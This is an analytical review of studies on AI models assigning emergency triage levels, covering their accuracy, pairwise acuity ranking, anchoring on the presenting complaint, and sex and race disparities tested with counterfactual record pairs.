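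A French study shows how badly local training can go wrong with too little data. Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, used transcripts of real triage conversations at Lille University Hospital, together with vital signs and other recorded data. Three senior emergency physicians set the correct level on the FRENCH scale from the information available at triage. The team compared three designs:

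- TRIAGEMASTER uses an older method to turn the text into numbers, and a small neural network to choose a level.
- URGENTIAPARSE uses FlauBERT, a French language model from 2019, to turn the text into numbers, and decision trees to choose a level. FlauBERT is much smaller than a modern chatbot model and does not follow written instructions.
- EMERGINET learns to represent patients and triage levels in the same numerical space, then gives each patient the nearest level.

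Lansiaux and colleagues' main result is a kappa of 0.800 for URGENTIAPARSE, compared with 0.560 for EMERGINET, 0.370 for TRIAGEMASTER and 0.080 for the hospital's nurses. They also report that URGENTIAPARSE correctly classified every patient in its training data but only half of the patients held back for validation. They call this severe overfitting, which means the model had memorised its training examples.

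The reported accuracy figures seem to include the training patients. URGENTIAPARSE's reported accuracy is 90.0%, which matches being right for all 526 training patients and half of the 131 validation patients. On the validation patients alone, the ranking reverses, with accuracy of about 72% for TRIAGEMASTER, 60% for EMERGINET and 50% for URGENTIAPARSE. A program that put everyone at level 3B, the most common level, would have been right 54% of the time.

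The nurses' figure is no more reliable. According to the paper's results, only 49.8% of the nurses' levels were within one level of the physicians', so the two would have differed by more than one level for about 330 patients, but elsewhere the paper gives the number as 47. The sample was also unusual. Fewer than ten volunteer nurses recorded 657 of the department's 73,236 visits, and only four of the recorded patients were at level 1. The study shows that researchers can record and transcribe triage conversations, but it is not evidence that a model triages better than nurses.

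### Choosing the sicker of two patients

Some researchers give a model the records of two patients and ask which one is sicker. In *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults*, Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 pairs from adult visits to a San Francisco hospital. The patients in each pair had different ESI levels, and there were 1,000 pairs for each combination of levels. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 read the patient histories from the emergency doctors' notes, without vital signs, and picked the patient with the more urgent level in 89% of pairs. On 500 of the pairs, GPT-4 scored 88% and a resident physician, the study's lead author, scored 86%.

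Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, ran a similar test on 114,052 pairs of children's visits in northern California. They used GPT-5-mini (August 2025 version) and included vital signs and guidance from the ESI handbook. The model was right in 73% of pairs.

| ESI levels of the two patients | GPT-4, adults | GPT-5-mini, children |
|---|---|---|
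| 1 and 2 | 86% | 61% |
| 2 and 3 | 75% | 78% |
| 3 and 4 | 85% | 65% |
| 4 and 5 | 68% | 70% |
| 1 and 5 | 100% | 96% |

The two tests differed in difficulty, so the fall from 89% to 73% does not mean that newer models are worse. Williams and colleagues used equal numbers of each combination of acuity levels, which gave them many easy pairs, such as a level 1 with a level 5. When they reweighted the results to match the hospital's real mix of patients, GPT-4's score fell to 83%. Narang and colleagues kept roughly the natural mix of patients, and half of their pairs combined a level 3 with a level 4.

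The remaining gap may reflect a real difficulty with children. GPT-5-mini tended to pick the younger child as the sicker one. When an infant was sicker than an adolescent, it was right 89% of the time, but when the adolescent was sicker, it was right only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Earlier research cited by Narang and colleagues found that clinicians also tend to overtriage younger children and undertriage older ones. The triage levels used to judge the model therefore probably already overstated how sick younger children were relative to older ones, and the model went further in the same direction.

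Narang and colleagues also checked the choices against outcomes. In pairs where only one child was admitted, the clinicians' ESI levels identified that child in 91% of cases and the model in 85%. The model did at least as well as the ESI levels at identifying the child who spent longer in intensive care or who died within 30 days, though only 217 pairs included a death.

A pairwise score is a poor guide to how often a model would assign the correct level, because guessing gets half of all pairs right and a model can rank patients perfectly while getting every level wrong. This would happen if four patients belonged at levels 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the model put them at 1, 2, 3 and 4.

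Errors also accumulate when a model has to make more than one comparison. To place a new patient at level 3 by comparison, a model would have to judge the patient less urgent than a typical level 2 patient and more urgent than a typical level 4 patient. If the two judgements were independent and as accurate as those in the table, GPT-4 would get both right for about 64% of level 3 adults (0.75 × 0.85), and GPT-5-mini for about 51% of level 3 children (0.78 × 0.65). These rough estimates are far below 89% and 73%.

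Narang and colleagues defend the method by arguing that the purpose of triage is to put patients in order. They say clinicians use levels because ranking every patient individually is impractical for people, whereas a model could keep reordering a waiting room as patients' conditions change. This argument is somewhat persuasive for patients who are all going to wait. But a level 1 patient needs treatment at once whoever else is there, and a ranking doesn't show whether the patient at the top is in danger.

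Pairwise choices may not produce a stable ranking. A model might put patient A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, so that no order fits all three choices. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) looked for such circles in the choices of three small open models, using emergency visits from Boston as one of their tests. They also measured how much the final ranking changed from one run to the next. On the emergency visits, Llama-3-8B produced the fewest circles but the least stable rankings, while Qwen2.5-7B produced the most circles but the most stable rankings. Larger and newer models may be more consistent, but a hospital would have to test for both problems. Ranking 30 patients by comparing every pair would also take 435 comparisons.

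### Diagnosis at the moment of triage

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, included an experiment set partly at triage, but it measured diagnosis, and neither the model nor the doctors assigned an acuity level. Press reports in April 2026 nevertheless presented the paper as evidence that AI could do triage. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* reported that the model "could conduct real world triage in emergency rooms".

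The experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected patients at a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three points: triage, the emergency doctor's assessment and admission. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing their source. At triage, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians, a lead of nine and 13 cases. By admission, the scores were closer, at 81.6% for o1 and 78.9% and 69.7% for the physicians.

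This is good evidence that a language model can suggest likely diagnoses from very little text, which could help a triage nurse think of a dangerous cause. But a diagnosis does not determine a triage level. A patient with asthma could be at level 1 if she needs help to breathe, or at level 5 if she has run out of inhalers and feels well. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and note that emergency decisions often centre on triage, immediate management and where the patient should go next. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the paper but called its press release too optimistic, because the task was to give a second opinion on diagnosis, not to make decisions in real time.

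Another experiment in the paper is closer to what triage requires. Brodeur and colleagues used teaching cases to count how many of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared on each list at the initial triage stage. The earlier preview version of o1 included a median of 92% of them, but did not do significantly better than GPT-4 or the physicians.

### Why the results vary so much

The mix of patients and the choice of reference standard can change kappa so much that a difference of 0.3 between two studies may have nothing to do with which model is better. In Thessaloniki, DeepSeek v3.1 matched the physicians' exact level in 59.4% of cases and had a kappa of 0.467. In Hong Kong, the slightly older DeepSeek-V3, without retrieval, matched the panel in only 54.2% of cases, yet had a kappa of 0.801. For the Hong Kong sample, Wong and Wong deliberately included extra patients from the rarest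 categories, which tends to raise kappa. Their pilot study used 200 randomly chosen visits to the same hospital, with the original staff's categories as the standard, and the prompt-only kappa was about 0.50.

Measured accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. Gaber and colleagues reported a second accuracy figure that counted levels one step too urgent as correct too. Under that rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 64.4% to 82.4% for the same answers.

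On average, missing vital signs seem to matter less than one might expect. In Gaber and colleagues' study, adding them raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by only 2.2 percentage points. When Aljohani and colleagues removed them, their trained model's disagreement with the nurses rose from 25.9% to 29.8% of cases, while GPT-4o's fell because it overtriaged fewer children. But averages are a poor guide to the effect on patients whose level depends on a single reading, such as the coughing man, who would look exactly like a level 3 patient without his saturation reading of 90%.

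Notes written after triage can give a model an advantage. In both pairwise studies, doctors wrote their notes after nurses had assigned the levels, so the notes could include symptoms that emerged only under further questioning. The delay can also put the model at a disadvantage, because the patient may have improved or deteriorated since the nurse chose the level used as the correct answer. Srirag and colleagues used unfolding conversations instead of finished records, and accuracy fell.

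The form of the input can matter more than the size of the model. Aljohani and colleagues gave the same patients to nine untrained models, once as raw triage notes and once as short summaries. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, disagreed with the nurses in 83% of cases with the raw notes and 53% with the summaries. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 59% and 52%. A published score therefore applies only to the set-up tested, including the prompt and the way software prepares the notes, and a hospital that changes any part of it needs to test again.

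Model versions also complicate the comparison. The newest general-purpose model in these studies of completed records is GPT-5.2, which Halıcı and colleagues compared with routine triage in Kütahya. None of the studies tested a model from the second half of 2026, so the low scores in Thessaloniki are weak evidence about what current models can do.

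## Anchoring on the presenting complaint

A triage nurse learns about a patient bit by bit, usually starting with the presenting complaint. Anchoring means giving early information too much weight and failing to revise when later information arrives. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* traces it to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described how even an arbitrary starting number pulls later estimates towards it. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* gives a medical version, in which a clinician's final probability estimate stays too close to the first.

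The word "inappropriately" matters because ESI rightly gives the complaint a lot of weight. A nurse can often answer the first two ESI questions from the complaint, the patient's appearance and the first vital signs. A man whose chest pain may come from his heart is likely to stay at level 2 whatever he says about allergies and medicines, so a model would be right to choose level 2 after his first sentence and keep it.

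Anchoring also differs from insensitivity to a piece of information. Suppose a model assigns level 3 to the coughing man with an oxygen saturation of 90%, who belongs at level 2. It may have anchored on level 3 after "cough" and adjusted too little afterwards, or it may give saturation readings too little weight wherever they appear. Changing the order can separate these explanations. If the reading came before the cough, an anchored model would tend towards level 2, while a model that underweights saturation would still choose level 3. Rearranging the input might therefore help only if the model is anchoring.

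### Six models at five points in a conversation

The main test of anchoring in triage is the September 2026 study by Srirag and colleagues. They gave six models the complete records of 425 visits to the Boston hospital, then gave them simulated conversations between nurse and patient based on the same records. Privacy rules prevent researchers from accessing most real triage conversations. The simulated conversations averaged about 20 turns, and each model chose an ESI level at five checkpoints. The first came after four turns, by which time the patient had stated the complaint. The others came after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining turns. Two emergency clinicians wrote another 50 conversations to check that the findings did not depend on conversations generated by language models.

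The table shows each model's quadratic weighted kappa with the correct levels.

| Model | Full record | Simulated, after 4 turns | Simulated, at the end | Clinician-written, after 4 turns | Clinician-written, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.522 | 0.481 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.639 | 0.629 |
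| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.561 | 0.580 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.562 | 0.544 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.624 | 0.614 |

Every model did much worse on the simulated conversations than on the full records. No model improved significantly between the fourth turn and the end, and the two Qwen models got significantly worse. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model on records but one of the weaker ones on conversations, so a hospital could not have used the scores on records to pick the best model for conversations.

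The clinician-written conversations show the same plateau but not the same drop. Final kappas were between 0.48 and 0.63, not far below the scores on the Boston records. These cases had no matching records, so we can't tell how much the conversational format lowered the scores. The plateau is also less certain here, because the paper's charts show that 40 conversations were tested, not 50, and with so few, a real improvement of 0.2 could go unnoticed for some models.

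In both sets, the models' answers clustered at levels 2 and 3. Every model undertriaged level 1 patients at every checkpoint, and many level 4 and 5 patients got a more urgent level. The level 1 result is alarming but somewhat artificial, because most such patients skip the triage conversation.

The models agreed with one another far more than with the correct triage levels. On the simulated conversations, the average kappa between pairs of models was 0.71 to 0.73. A hospital could not fix the problem by taking the majority answer from several models, since they mostly make the same mistakes.

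Srirag and colleagues also tried three ways of getting better answers: the models' built-in reasoning modes, a step-by-step prompt that made the model list the vital signs and warning symptoms and then choose a branch of the ESI algorithm, and a majority vote over five answers from the same model. None removed the plateau, and most made the scores worse. At the end of the simulated conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.346 with the plain prompt, 0.289 with reasoning and 0.263 with the step-by-step prompt. GPT-5.5's reasoning mode raised kappa from 0.522 to 0.692 at the start of the clinician-written conversations, but by the end its kappa was 0.405, lower than with the plain prompt.

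Albalawi and colleagues found something similar with GPT-5.2. When they added instructions to reason through the ESI steps, its accuracy on records with conversations fell from 71.1% to 65.5%.

### Deleting, moving and shuffling the complaint

Srirag and colleagues altered the text of the conversations and measured how much each model's kappa changed, to find out which part of a conversation determined the triage level. The ranges below cover all six models on the simulated conversations.

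| Change to the conversation | Change in kappa at the first checkpoint | Change in kappa at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the four turns containing the complaint | −0.03 to −0.21 | −0.01 to −0.09 |
| Move those four turns to the end | same as deleting them | −0.03 to +0.01 |
| Shuffle the turns | −0.09 to −0.25 | −0.03 to +0.02 |
| Delete the first half of the later turns | about 0 | −0.01 to +0.01 |

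Srirag and colleagues conclude that the complaint anchors the level at every checkpoint. The first column supports this claim for early answers, since models did worse when they started from another part of the conversation. The last row also fits, because removing half of what followed the complaint made almost no difference.

But the results at the end of the conversation fit anchoring poorly. Once a model had read everything, shuffling the turns had no detectable effect on its kappa, and it made little difference whether the complaint came first or last. If the models had given the complaint extra weight because it came early, moving it to the end should have changed their answers. Even deleting the complaint lowered kappa by only 0.02 for GPT-5.5 and 0.01 for the larger Gemma model.

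The models could probably do without the presenting complaint because the rest of the conversation revealed it. A patient who says how long he has been coughing has told the model why he came. When Srirag and colleagues asked the models to write the complaint from the later turns alone, the answers were fairly close in meaning to the recorded complaints, with similarity scores between 0.57 and 0.77, where 1 means the same meaning.

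The models may assign levels from a rough outline of the patient's problem, which they can get from whichever turns they have, and further details may not improve the result. This would be closer to insensitivity than to anchoring in the strict sense. Kappa can't settle the question because it is an average. Shuffling might move some patients to the right level and others to the wrong one, leaving kappa unchanged. A better test would be the share of patients whose level changed, especially among those with one late finding that ought to change it.

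### Warning signs and surprisal

The models noticed at least some warning signs, so missing them altogether does not explain their failures. Srirag and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to list red flags, such as signs of a stroke or a dangerous vital sign, in the turns after the complaint, and counted only those that both models listed. The average count was 3.8 for level 1 patients and 1.8 for level 5 patients in the simulated conversations, and 5.0 and 0.8 in the clinician-written ones. The larger difference between the two levels in the clinician-written set may be why the models scored higher on it.

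The researchers then measured whether the correct level became more probable to the models as the conversation went on. They used surprisal, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the correct answer:

S = −ln p(correct level, given the conversation so far)

Surprisal is 0 when a model gives the correct level a probability of 100%, 1.61 when it gives all five levels equal probability, and 4.61 when it gives the correct level a probability of 1%.

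On the simulated conversations, average surprisal rose for all four models that could be tested this way. For Qwen-3.5-9B, it rose from 2.22 after four turns to 2.96 at the end, equivalent to giving the correct level a probability of 11% and then 5%. For Gemma-4-31B, it rose from 8.45 to 10.27. From the start, all four models did worse than an even spread of probability across the levels, which would have scored 1.61. On the clinician-written conversations, surprisal rose for three of the models and fell for one.

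Srirag and colleagues take this as evidence that the models extract the relevant facts but fail to integrate them into a decision. However, surprisal can also rise because a model becomes more confident. Suppose a model is right about one patient and wrong about another. Early on, it gives the correct level a probability of 60% for the first patient and 20% for the second, so its average surprisal is 1.06. Later it becomes surer of both answers, and the probabilities are 95% and 1%. Its average surprisal is now 2.33, although its answers have not changed. Since kappa stayed roughly flat while surprisal rose, growing confidence in wrong answers probably explains at least part of the increase.

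The study also does not show any one model finding the red flags and then giving the correct level a lower probability. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 listed the red flags, while the surprisal figures come from the Gemma and Qwen models.

### Deciding now or waiting for more

In another test, the models could choose a level at each checkpoint or wait for the next one. By the halfway checkpoint, each model had settled on a level for between 68% and 89% of the simulated conversations. Three clinicians did the same task on 50 of the conversations and tended to wait longer.

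The clinicians' kappa scores were much higher than the models'. On those 50 conversations, the best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295, GPT-5.5 scored 0.280, and the two smallest models scored close to zero. The clinicians scored 0.929, 0.943 and 0.887. The paper's abstract gives their range as 0.887 to 0.929, but its table of individual results includes the 0.943 and is the better source.

The models did no better when they had to read to the end, so deciding early does not explain the gap. The 0.295 figure does make them look somewhat worse than the study's other results do. When Gemma-4-31B had to answer at every checkpoint, its kappa across all 425 conversations was between 0.457 and 0.497, which is still only about half the clinicians' kappa.

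### How much the simulated conversations can show

The conversations may not contain the evidence that the models failed to use, so the comparison with clinicians matters a great deal. *TriageSim* (Srirag, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that produced 375 of the 425 conversations. One language model holds the patient's record and gives out vital signs on request, a second plays the nurse, and a third plays the patient. The patient model receives a personality, the complaint and a pain score, but not the vital signs or the symptoms that go with the complaint.

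When the simulated nurse asks whether a patient's chest pain spreads to his arm, the answer is therefore made up and has no connection to the real patient in Boston, whose triage level is still treated as correct. Vital signs do come from the record, but only when the nurse asks for them. Even the simulated nurses instructed to follow guidelines strictly checked vital signs an average of only 2.9 times per conversation. Some of the drop from records to conversations may reflect this missing information.

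Invented answers could also make a patient sound sicker or healthier than the real one was. A model that moved away from the recorded level would then be responding correctly to the text, and the shared misleading text would easily explain why the six models agreed so strongly. The simulated nurses' own decisions give this idea some support, since the most cautious nurses overtriaged about 40% of patients and the others did so only slightly less often. An emergency clinician reviewed 50 of the conversations and agreed with nearly all the red flags the simulated nurses had noted, but the review did not test whether each conversation pointed to the recorded level.

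The clinicians' scores are the best evidence against these doubts. If three people could recover the recorded level almost perfectly from the same text, it must have contained the information needed. But the scores are surprisingly high, given that pooled agreement for ESI in earlier research was 0.791. The nurses who assigned the Boston labels had also seen the patients, while these clinicians had only a partly invented conversation. Roughly equal numbers of patients at each level would raise kappa, though the models had the same advantage.

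The clinicians were also less experienced than the paper's word "expert" suggests. They were a doctor with two years of emergency work, a nurse with one year, and a doctor with three months. All three became co-authors, although they did not see the correct levels or the models' answers. The gap is too wide to dismiss, but its size needs confirming with more clinicians, preferably ones unconnected with the study.

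### Real conversations in three Korean hospitals

*Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* uses recordings of 1,057 real triage conversations from 2022, which avoids the problem of invented answers. The researchers gave the models the full transcripts in Korean, with no vital signs except those spoken aloud. All the patients were at levels 3 to 5 on the Korean scale, because asking sicker patients for consent could have delayed their treatment. The main question was whether a model could tell level 3 patients, whom the study calls urgent, from those at levels 4 and 5. The triage nurse's level was the reference standard.

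The most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right in 73.8% of cases. Calling every patient urgent would have been almost as accurate, since 72.0% were at level 3, but the model identified 68% of the urgent patients and 89% of the non-urgent ones. That gives an unweighted kappa of about 0.47. Emergency physicians who reviewed 50 of the cases had a kappa of 0.793 with the nurses.

Changing the prompt mostly changed how cautious the models were. The researchers added three example cases and an instruction to avoid undertriage when in doubt. Gemini 2.5 Flash then identified 89% of the urgent patients but only 33% of the non-urgent ones, and its overall accuracy stayed about the same.

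The study's most useful evidence on anchoring is its review of the 62 cases that the three best models all got wrong in the same way. The reviewers blamed four of these on the nurse. In 13 of the 26 overtriaged cases, the patient had a minor injury and the conversation mentioned pain or bleeding. The models also tended to call any head injury urgent, regardless of how mild it was or how it happened. They may have given the presenting complaint too much weight, but they could equally have been reacting to alarming words anywhere in the conversation. The researchers did not shorten or reorder the conversations, so they could not distinguish between these explanations.

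Many of the undertriaged cases had a simpler explanation. In 12 of the 36, the transcript omitted that another hospital or a clinic had referred the patient. In others, patients played down their symptoms. However well a model used the transcript, it would have lacked the information to triage either group correctly.

### When the model asks the questions

*ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) introduces a test in which the model can ask about missing information, which it cannot do when it reads someone else's conversation. The paper is also the source of the other 50 simulated conversations in the anchoring study. Its software draws on 4,041 visits to the Boston hospital and gives the model playing the clinician the patient's age, first vital signs and past diagnoses. The simulated patient holds the rest, including the complaint, home medicines and medical history. A checking program links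 each fact the patient reveals to an entry in the real record, so these conversations should contain far fewer invented details than those from TriageSim.

Eleven models each questioned the same simulated patients for up to ten rounds. They performed almost equally at first, uncovering about 19% of the available facts after two rounds and 53% after six, but by the tenth round they ranged from 58% to 68%. The models that uncovered the most facts tended to combine specific questions about symptoms with open ones, which let patients mention things the model had not asked about.

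Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the facts were useful for triage. They trained a simple statistical classifier on other patients, then gave it the facts from the original conversations, adding each fact as it emerged. Its accuracy rose to 59% by the tenth round, compared with 42% for always choosing the most common triage level. So information that comes out during a conversation can improve a triage decision, at least for a program trained on local data. However, some of the improvement must come from the complaint itself, which was one of the facts the patient revealed.

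Asking good questions and choosing the right ESI level were separate skills. GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, uncovered the most facts. But when all the models chose a level after reading the same completed conversations from 1,013 visits, it had the lowest kappa, 0.052, and undertriaged 62% of patients. Claude Fable 5 was only average at uncovering facts but had the highest kappa, 0.517.

These results are also the best available evidence on whether newer models still have the problem. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 came out after the versions that Srirag and colleagues tested. GPT-5.6 had a kappa of 0.400, and the two models undertriaged 37% to 41% of patients. The mix of patients differed between the studies, so the kappas are not strictly comparable, but neither model's was close to the clinicians' 0.9. Both companies have since released newer models, which may do better. Zhu and colleagues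 did not score the models' triage levels partway through the conversations, so their study can't show whether the plateau persists.

### Misleading remarks

A more direct test for anchoring adds a misleading remark to a case and changes nothing else. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) did this with a tool that advises the public on how soon to seek care, not one that assigns triage levels in a hospital. In some versions of each written case, the patient passed on either false reassurance, such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious, or a false alarm.

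In borderline cases, where physicians accepted either of two neighbouring urgency levels, the tool's recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers after a misleading remark and 3.3% without one. Nearly all the shifts after a misleading remark stayed within those two levels. In cases with one clearly correct answer, the remarks had no significant effect on undertriage.

Emergency departments have many borderline cases, and a model there would also read remarks like these, because patients repeat what relatives and other doctors have told them. But the study varied whether a remark was present, not when it appeared. It shows that an irrelevant opinion can sway a model, which is a broader weakness than anchoring on early information.

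### Anchoring in clinicians

Clinicians can also anchor on the recorded complaint. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023, *JAMA Internal Medicine*) studied emergency patients with heart failure who came in short of breath. Heart failure is an obvious explanation, but a blood clot in the lungs can cause the same symptom. When the visit reason recorded at triage mentioned heart failure, doctors were less likely to test for a clot, and slower when they did. Yet doctors eventually found clots about as often in these patients as in the others, so the mention of heart failure was a poor reason to skip the test.

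This is stronger evidence of anchoring than the studies of models provide, because it compares similar patients whose notes began differently. It is still observational, so patients whose notes mentioned heart failure may have differed in ways the records did not capture. Other evidence about clinicians is weaker. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review, found only three studies that reported anchoring, two of which used interviews or other qualitative methods. The third examined patients who moved to intensive care within 48 hours of admission to a less intensive ward. Anchoring was the most prominent bias behind the mistaken diagnoses in 2019, but bias in a decision is easier to see once the patient is known to have got worse.

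No one has yet compared how strongly models and clinicians anchor. Srirag and colleagues showed that their three clinicians reached the right triage levels, but did not give them the shuffled conversations or the ones without a complaint. The clinicians also had no queue of patients and could take a break between cases, so a triage nurse with a full waiting room might decide sooner than they did.

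If models and doctors both rely too heavily on the complaint, the doctor may not catch the model's mistake. The triage level can also become an anchor. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* gives the example of patients whom doctors send home from a department's low-acuity area but would have admitted from its high-acuity area. A patient whom a model wrongly places at level 4 could therefore wait too long and then see a doctor who already expects a minor problem.

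## Differences by sex, race and other patient groups

Nurses give less urgent triage levels to some groups of patients than to others with the same complaint. A language model could repeat that pattern, reduce it or introduce a new one. Researchers have mostly looked for such differences by changing the patient's sex or race in a written record and asking the model again.

### Differences in ordinary triage

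In *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (2023), Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues examined 249,829 adult visits to seven emergency departments in the northeastern United States. All the visits were for chest pain, shortness of breath, abdominal pain, nausea or vomiting, or a fall. On average, nurses gave Hispanic patients less urgent ESI levels than White patients for all five complaints, and Black patients less urgent levels for all except shortness of breath. For chest pain, the average level was 2.55 for White patients, 2.62 for Black patients and 2.68 for Hispanic patients. Moving 13 of every 100 Hispanic patients to the next less urgent level would produce a gap as large as the 0.13 between White and Hispanic patients.

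Age explains part of the gap. The White patients had a median age of 56, compared with 41 for Black patients and 35 for Hispanic patients, and chest pain or a fall is more often serious in an older person. Among patients under 50, the gap between White and Hispanic patients shrank from 0.13 to 0.10 for chest pain and from 0.23 to 0.11 for falls.

Joseph and colleagues also compared how much work doctors did for each patient, using a standard US score for the effort and complexity of medical services. Among level 3 patients with abdominal pain, the average score was 4.45 for Black patients and 3.62 for White patients. This difference suggests that nurses underestimated how much care some Black patients would need. It is weaker evidence that those patients belonged at level 2, because level 3 covers anyone who needs two or more kinds of resource. The score also depends on how fully doctors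 write up a visit.

Patients whose main language was not English received slightly less urgent levels for three of the five complaints. Joseph and colleagues suggest that nurses who need an interpreter may cut the interview short and miss details.

Differences by race do not appear in every study. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* covers 74,564 visits for mental and behavioural health. Nurses undertriaged Hispanic, Black and White patients at nearly the same rate (8.1%, 8.3% and 8.5%). But they undertriaged 10.4% of patients who preferred Spanish, compared with 8.3% of those who preferred English.

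### Changing one detail in a record

Comparisons between groups of real patients always leave some doubt, because the groups may differ in ways the records don't show. A counterfactual test avoids this problem by giving the model the same case twice with one non-clinical detail changed.

In an invented example, a record describes Anna, a 61-year-old woman who has had a tight chest for an hour. Her heart rate is 88, her breathing rate 16 and her oxygen saturation 97%. A model assigns her level 3. A researcher then changes only "Anna" to "Peter" and "woman" to "man" and runs the model again. This time it assigns level 2. A pair of records that receives two different levels in this way is called a flip, and the flip rate is the share of all tested pairs that are flips.

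A flip doesn't show which answer was right. In this pair, Anna's level is probably wrong, since chest pain that may come from the heart justifies level 2. In another pair, the man might be overtriaged. Researchers leave out conditions such as pregnancy or prostate disease, because changing the sex would make the record absurd.

Studies should also report the direction of the flips. Suppose 12 of 100 pairs flip, with the woman's version getting the less urgent level in eight and the man's version in four. The flip rate is 12%, the ratio is 2 to 1 against women, and the net difference is four pairs in 100. If the flips had split six and six, the flip rate would still be 12%, but neither sex would be worse off overall.

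### Using a model to study nurses' decisions

Guerra-Adames and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, used a counterfactual test to look for bias in past triage decisions. They took the records of 144,888 adult visits to Bordeaux University Hospital and trained Mistral NeMo 12B, an open model, on half of them to predict the triage levels nurses had recorded. They then used a second model to rewrite the other half with the patient's sex changed, and compared the first model's predictions for the original and altered versions.

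The imitator was 1.1 percentage points more likely to give the less urgent level to the female version than to the male one. An earlier version of the paper reported about 2.1%, and other papers still quote that figure. Guerra-Adames and colleagues repeated the method on Boston records and found a figure of 2.2%.

The researchers had trained the model to copy one hospital's nurses, so these figures show how the model reproduced a pattern in the nurses' recorded decisions, not how an ordinary chatbot treats women. They measure the nurses only indirectly, and the model could have exaggerated or distorted the pattern.

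Two checks suggest that the pattern came at least partly from the records. First, a smaller model trained only on Bordeaux records showed a similar imbalance, although it was weaker on one of the two measures. Second, the imbalance appeared in records from female nurses but was close to zero in those from male nurses. The imitator was given the nurse's sex, so it may have learned a real difference between female and male nurses' decisions, but the study can't show why such a difference would exist.

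The effect is small. When the researchers changed the patient's sex from male to female in the notes, 4.9% of triage levels became less urgent and 3.6% became more urgent, so most of the changes cancelled out. On average, the female versions were rated 0.011 of a level less urgent. Guerra-Adames and colleagues say their method can suggest hypotheses but cannot establish bias at the bedside. They propose having clinicians triage original and altered notes without knowing the patient's sex.

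### Three kinds of equal treatment

Researchers use at least three definitions of fairness for a triage model:

- *Equal average levels.* The model gives men and women equally urgent levels overall, or puts the same share of each at levels 1 and 2.
- *Unchanged answers.* The model gives the same level when only the patient's sex changes. The flip rate measures failures of this kind.
- *Equal calibration.* Men and women whom the model puts at the same level turn out to need care equally often, for example as measured by hospital admission.

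A model can satisfy two of these definitions while failing the third completely. Suppose ten men and ten women arrive, and in each group five have chest pain and five have abdominal pain. The model assigns these levels:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 2 | 3 |
| Abdominal pain | 3 | 2 |

The average level is 2.5 for both sexes. Suppose two of the five patients in each cell of the table later need admission. Then 40% of the men and 40% of the women are admitted at both level 2 and level 3, so calibration is equal too. But changing the sex on any record changes the level, so the flip rate is 100%.

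A model can also give men and women different average triage levels without ever flipping. A model that ignores sex and puts everyone with chest pain at level 2 and everyone else at level 3 will never flip. If eight of ten men and two of ten women have chest pain, the average level is 2.2 for men and 2.8 for women. That difference may be appropriate. But if nurses write down fewer of women's symptoms, the women at level 3 may be sicker than the men there, and the model would then have unequal calibration even though it never flips.

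### Five models and 374,275 answers

Young and Matthews (2026) ran the most detailed counterfactual test of sex in triage, *EQUITRIAGE*. They took 9,346 Boston records, each with the complaint, vital signs, history and medicines, and added invented first names that fitted the patient's sex and race. They then made a second version of each record with the sex swapped and a new name. Five models assigned ESI levels under four sets of instructions, giving 374,275 answers.

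The ratio in this table is the number of flips in which the woman's version got the less urgent level, divided by the number in which the man's version did.

| Model | Flip rate, plain prompt | Ratio, women to men | Flip rate, step-by-step prompt | Flip rate, told to ignore demographics | Flip rate, name, age and sex hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 46.9% | 38.1% | 4.8% |
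| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 11.6% | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 57.5% | 11.3% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 46.9% | 34.3% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.9% | 48.9% | 63.5% |

With the plain prompt, DeepSeek and Gemini clearly gave women less urgent levels more often than men. Nemotron showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction, and the other two models showed no clear difference. The imbalance was greatest for chest pain. DeepSeek gave the woman's version the less urgent level in 91 chest-pain pairs and the man's version in 10.

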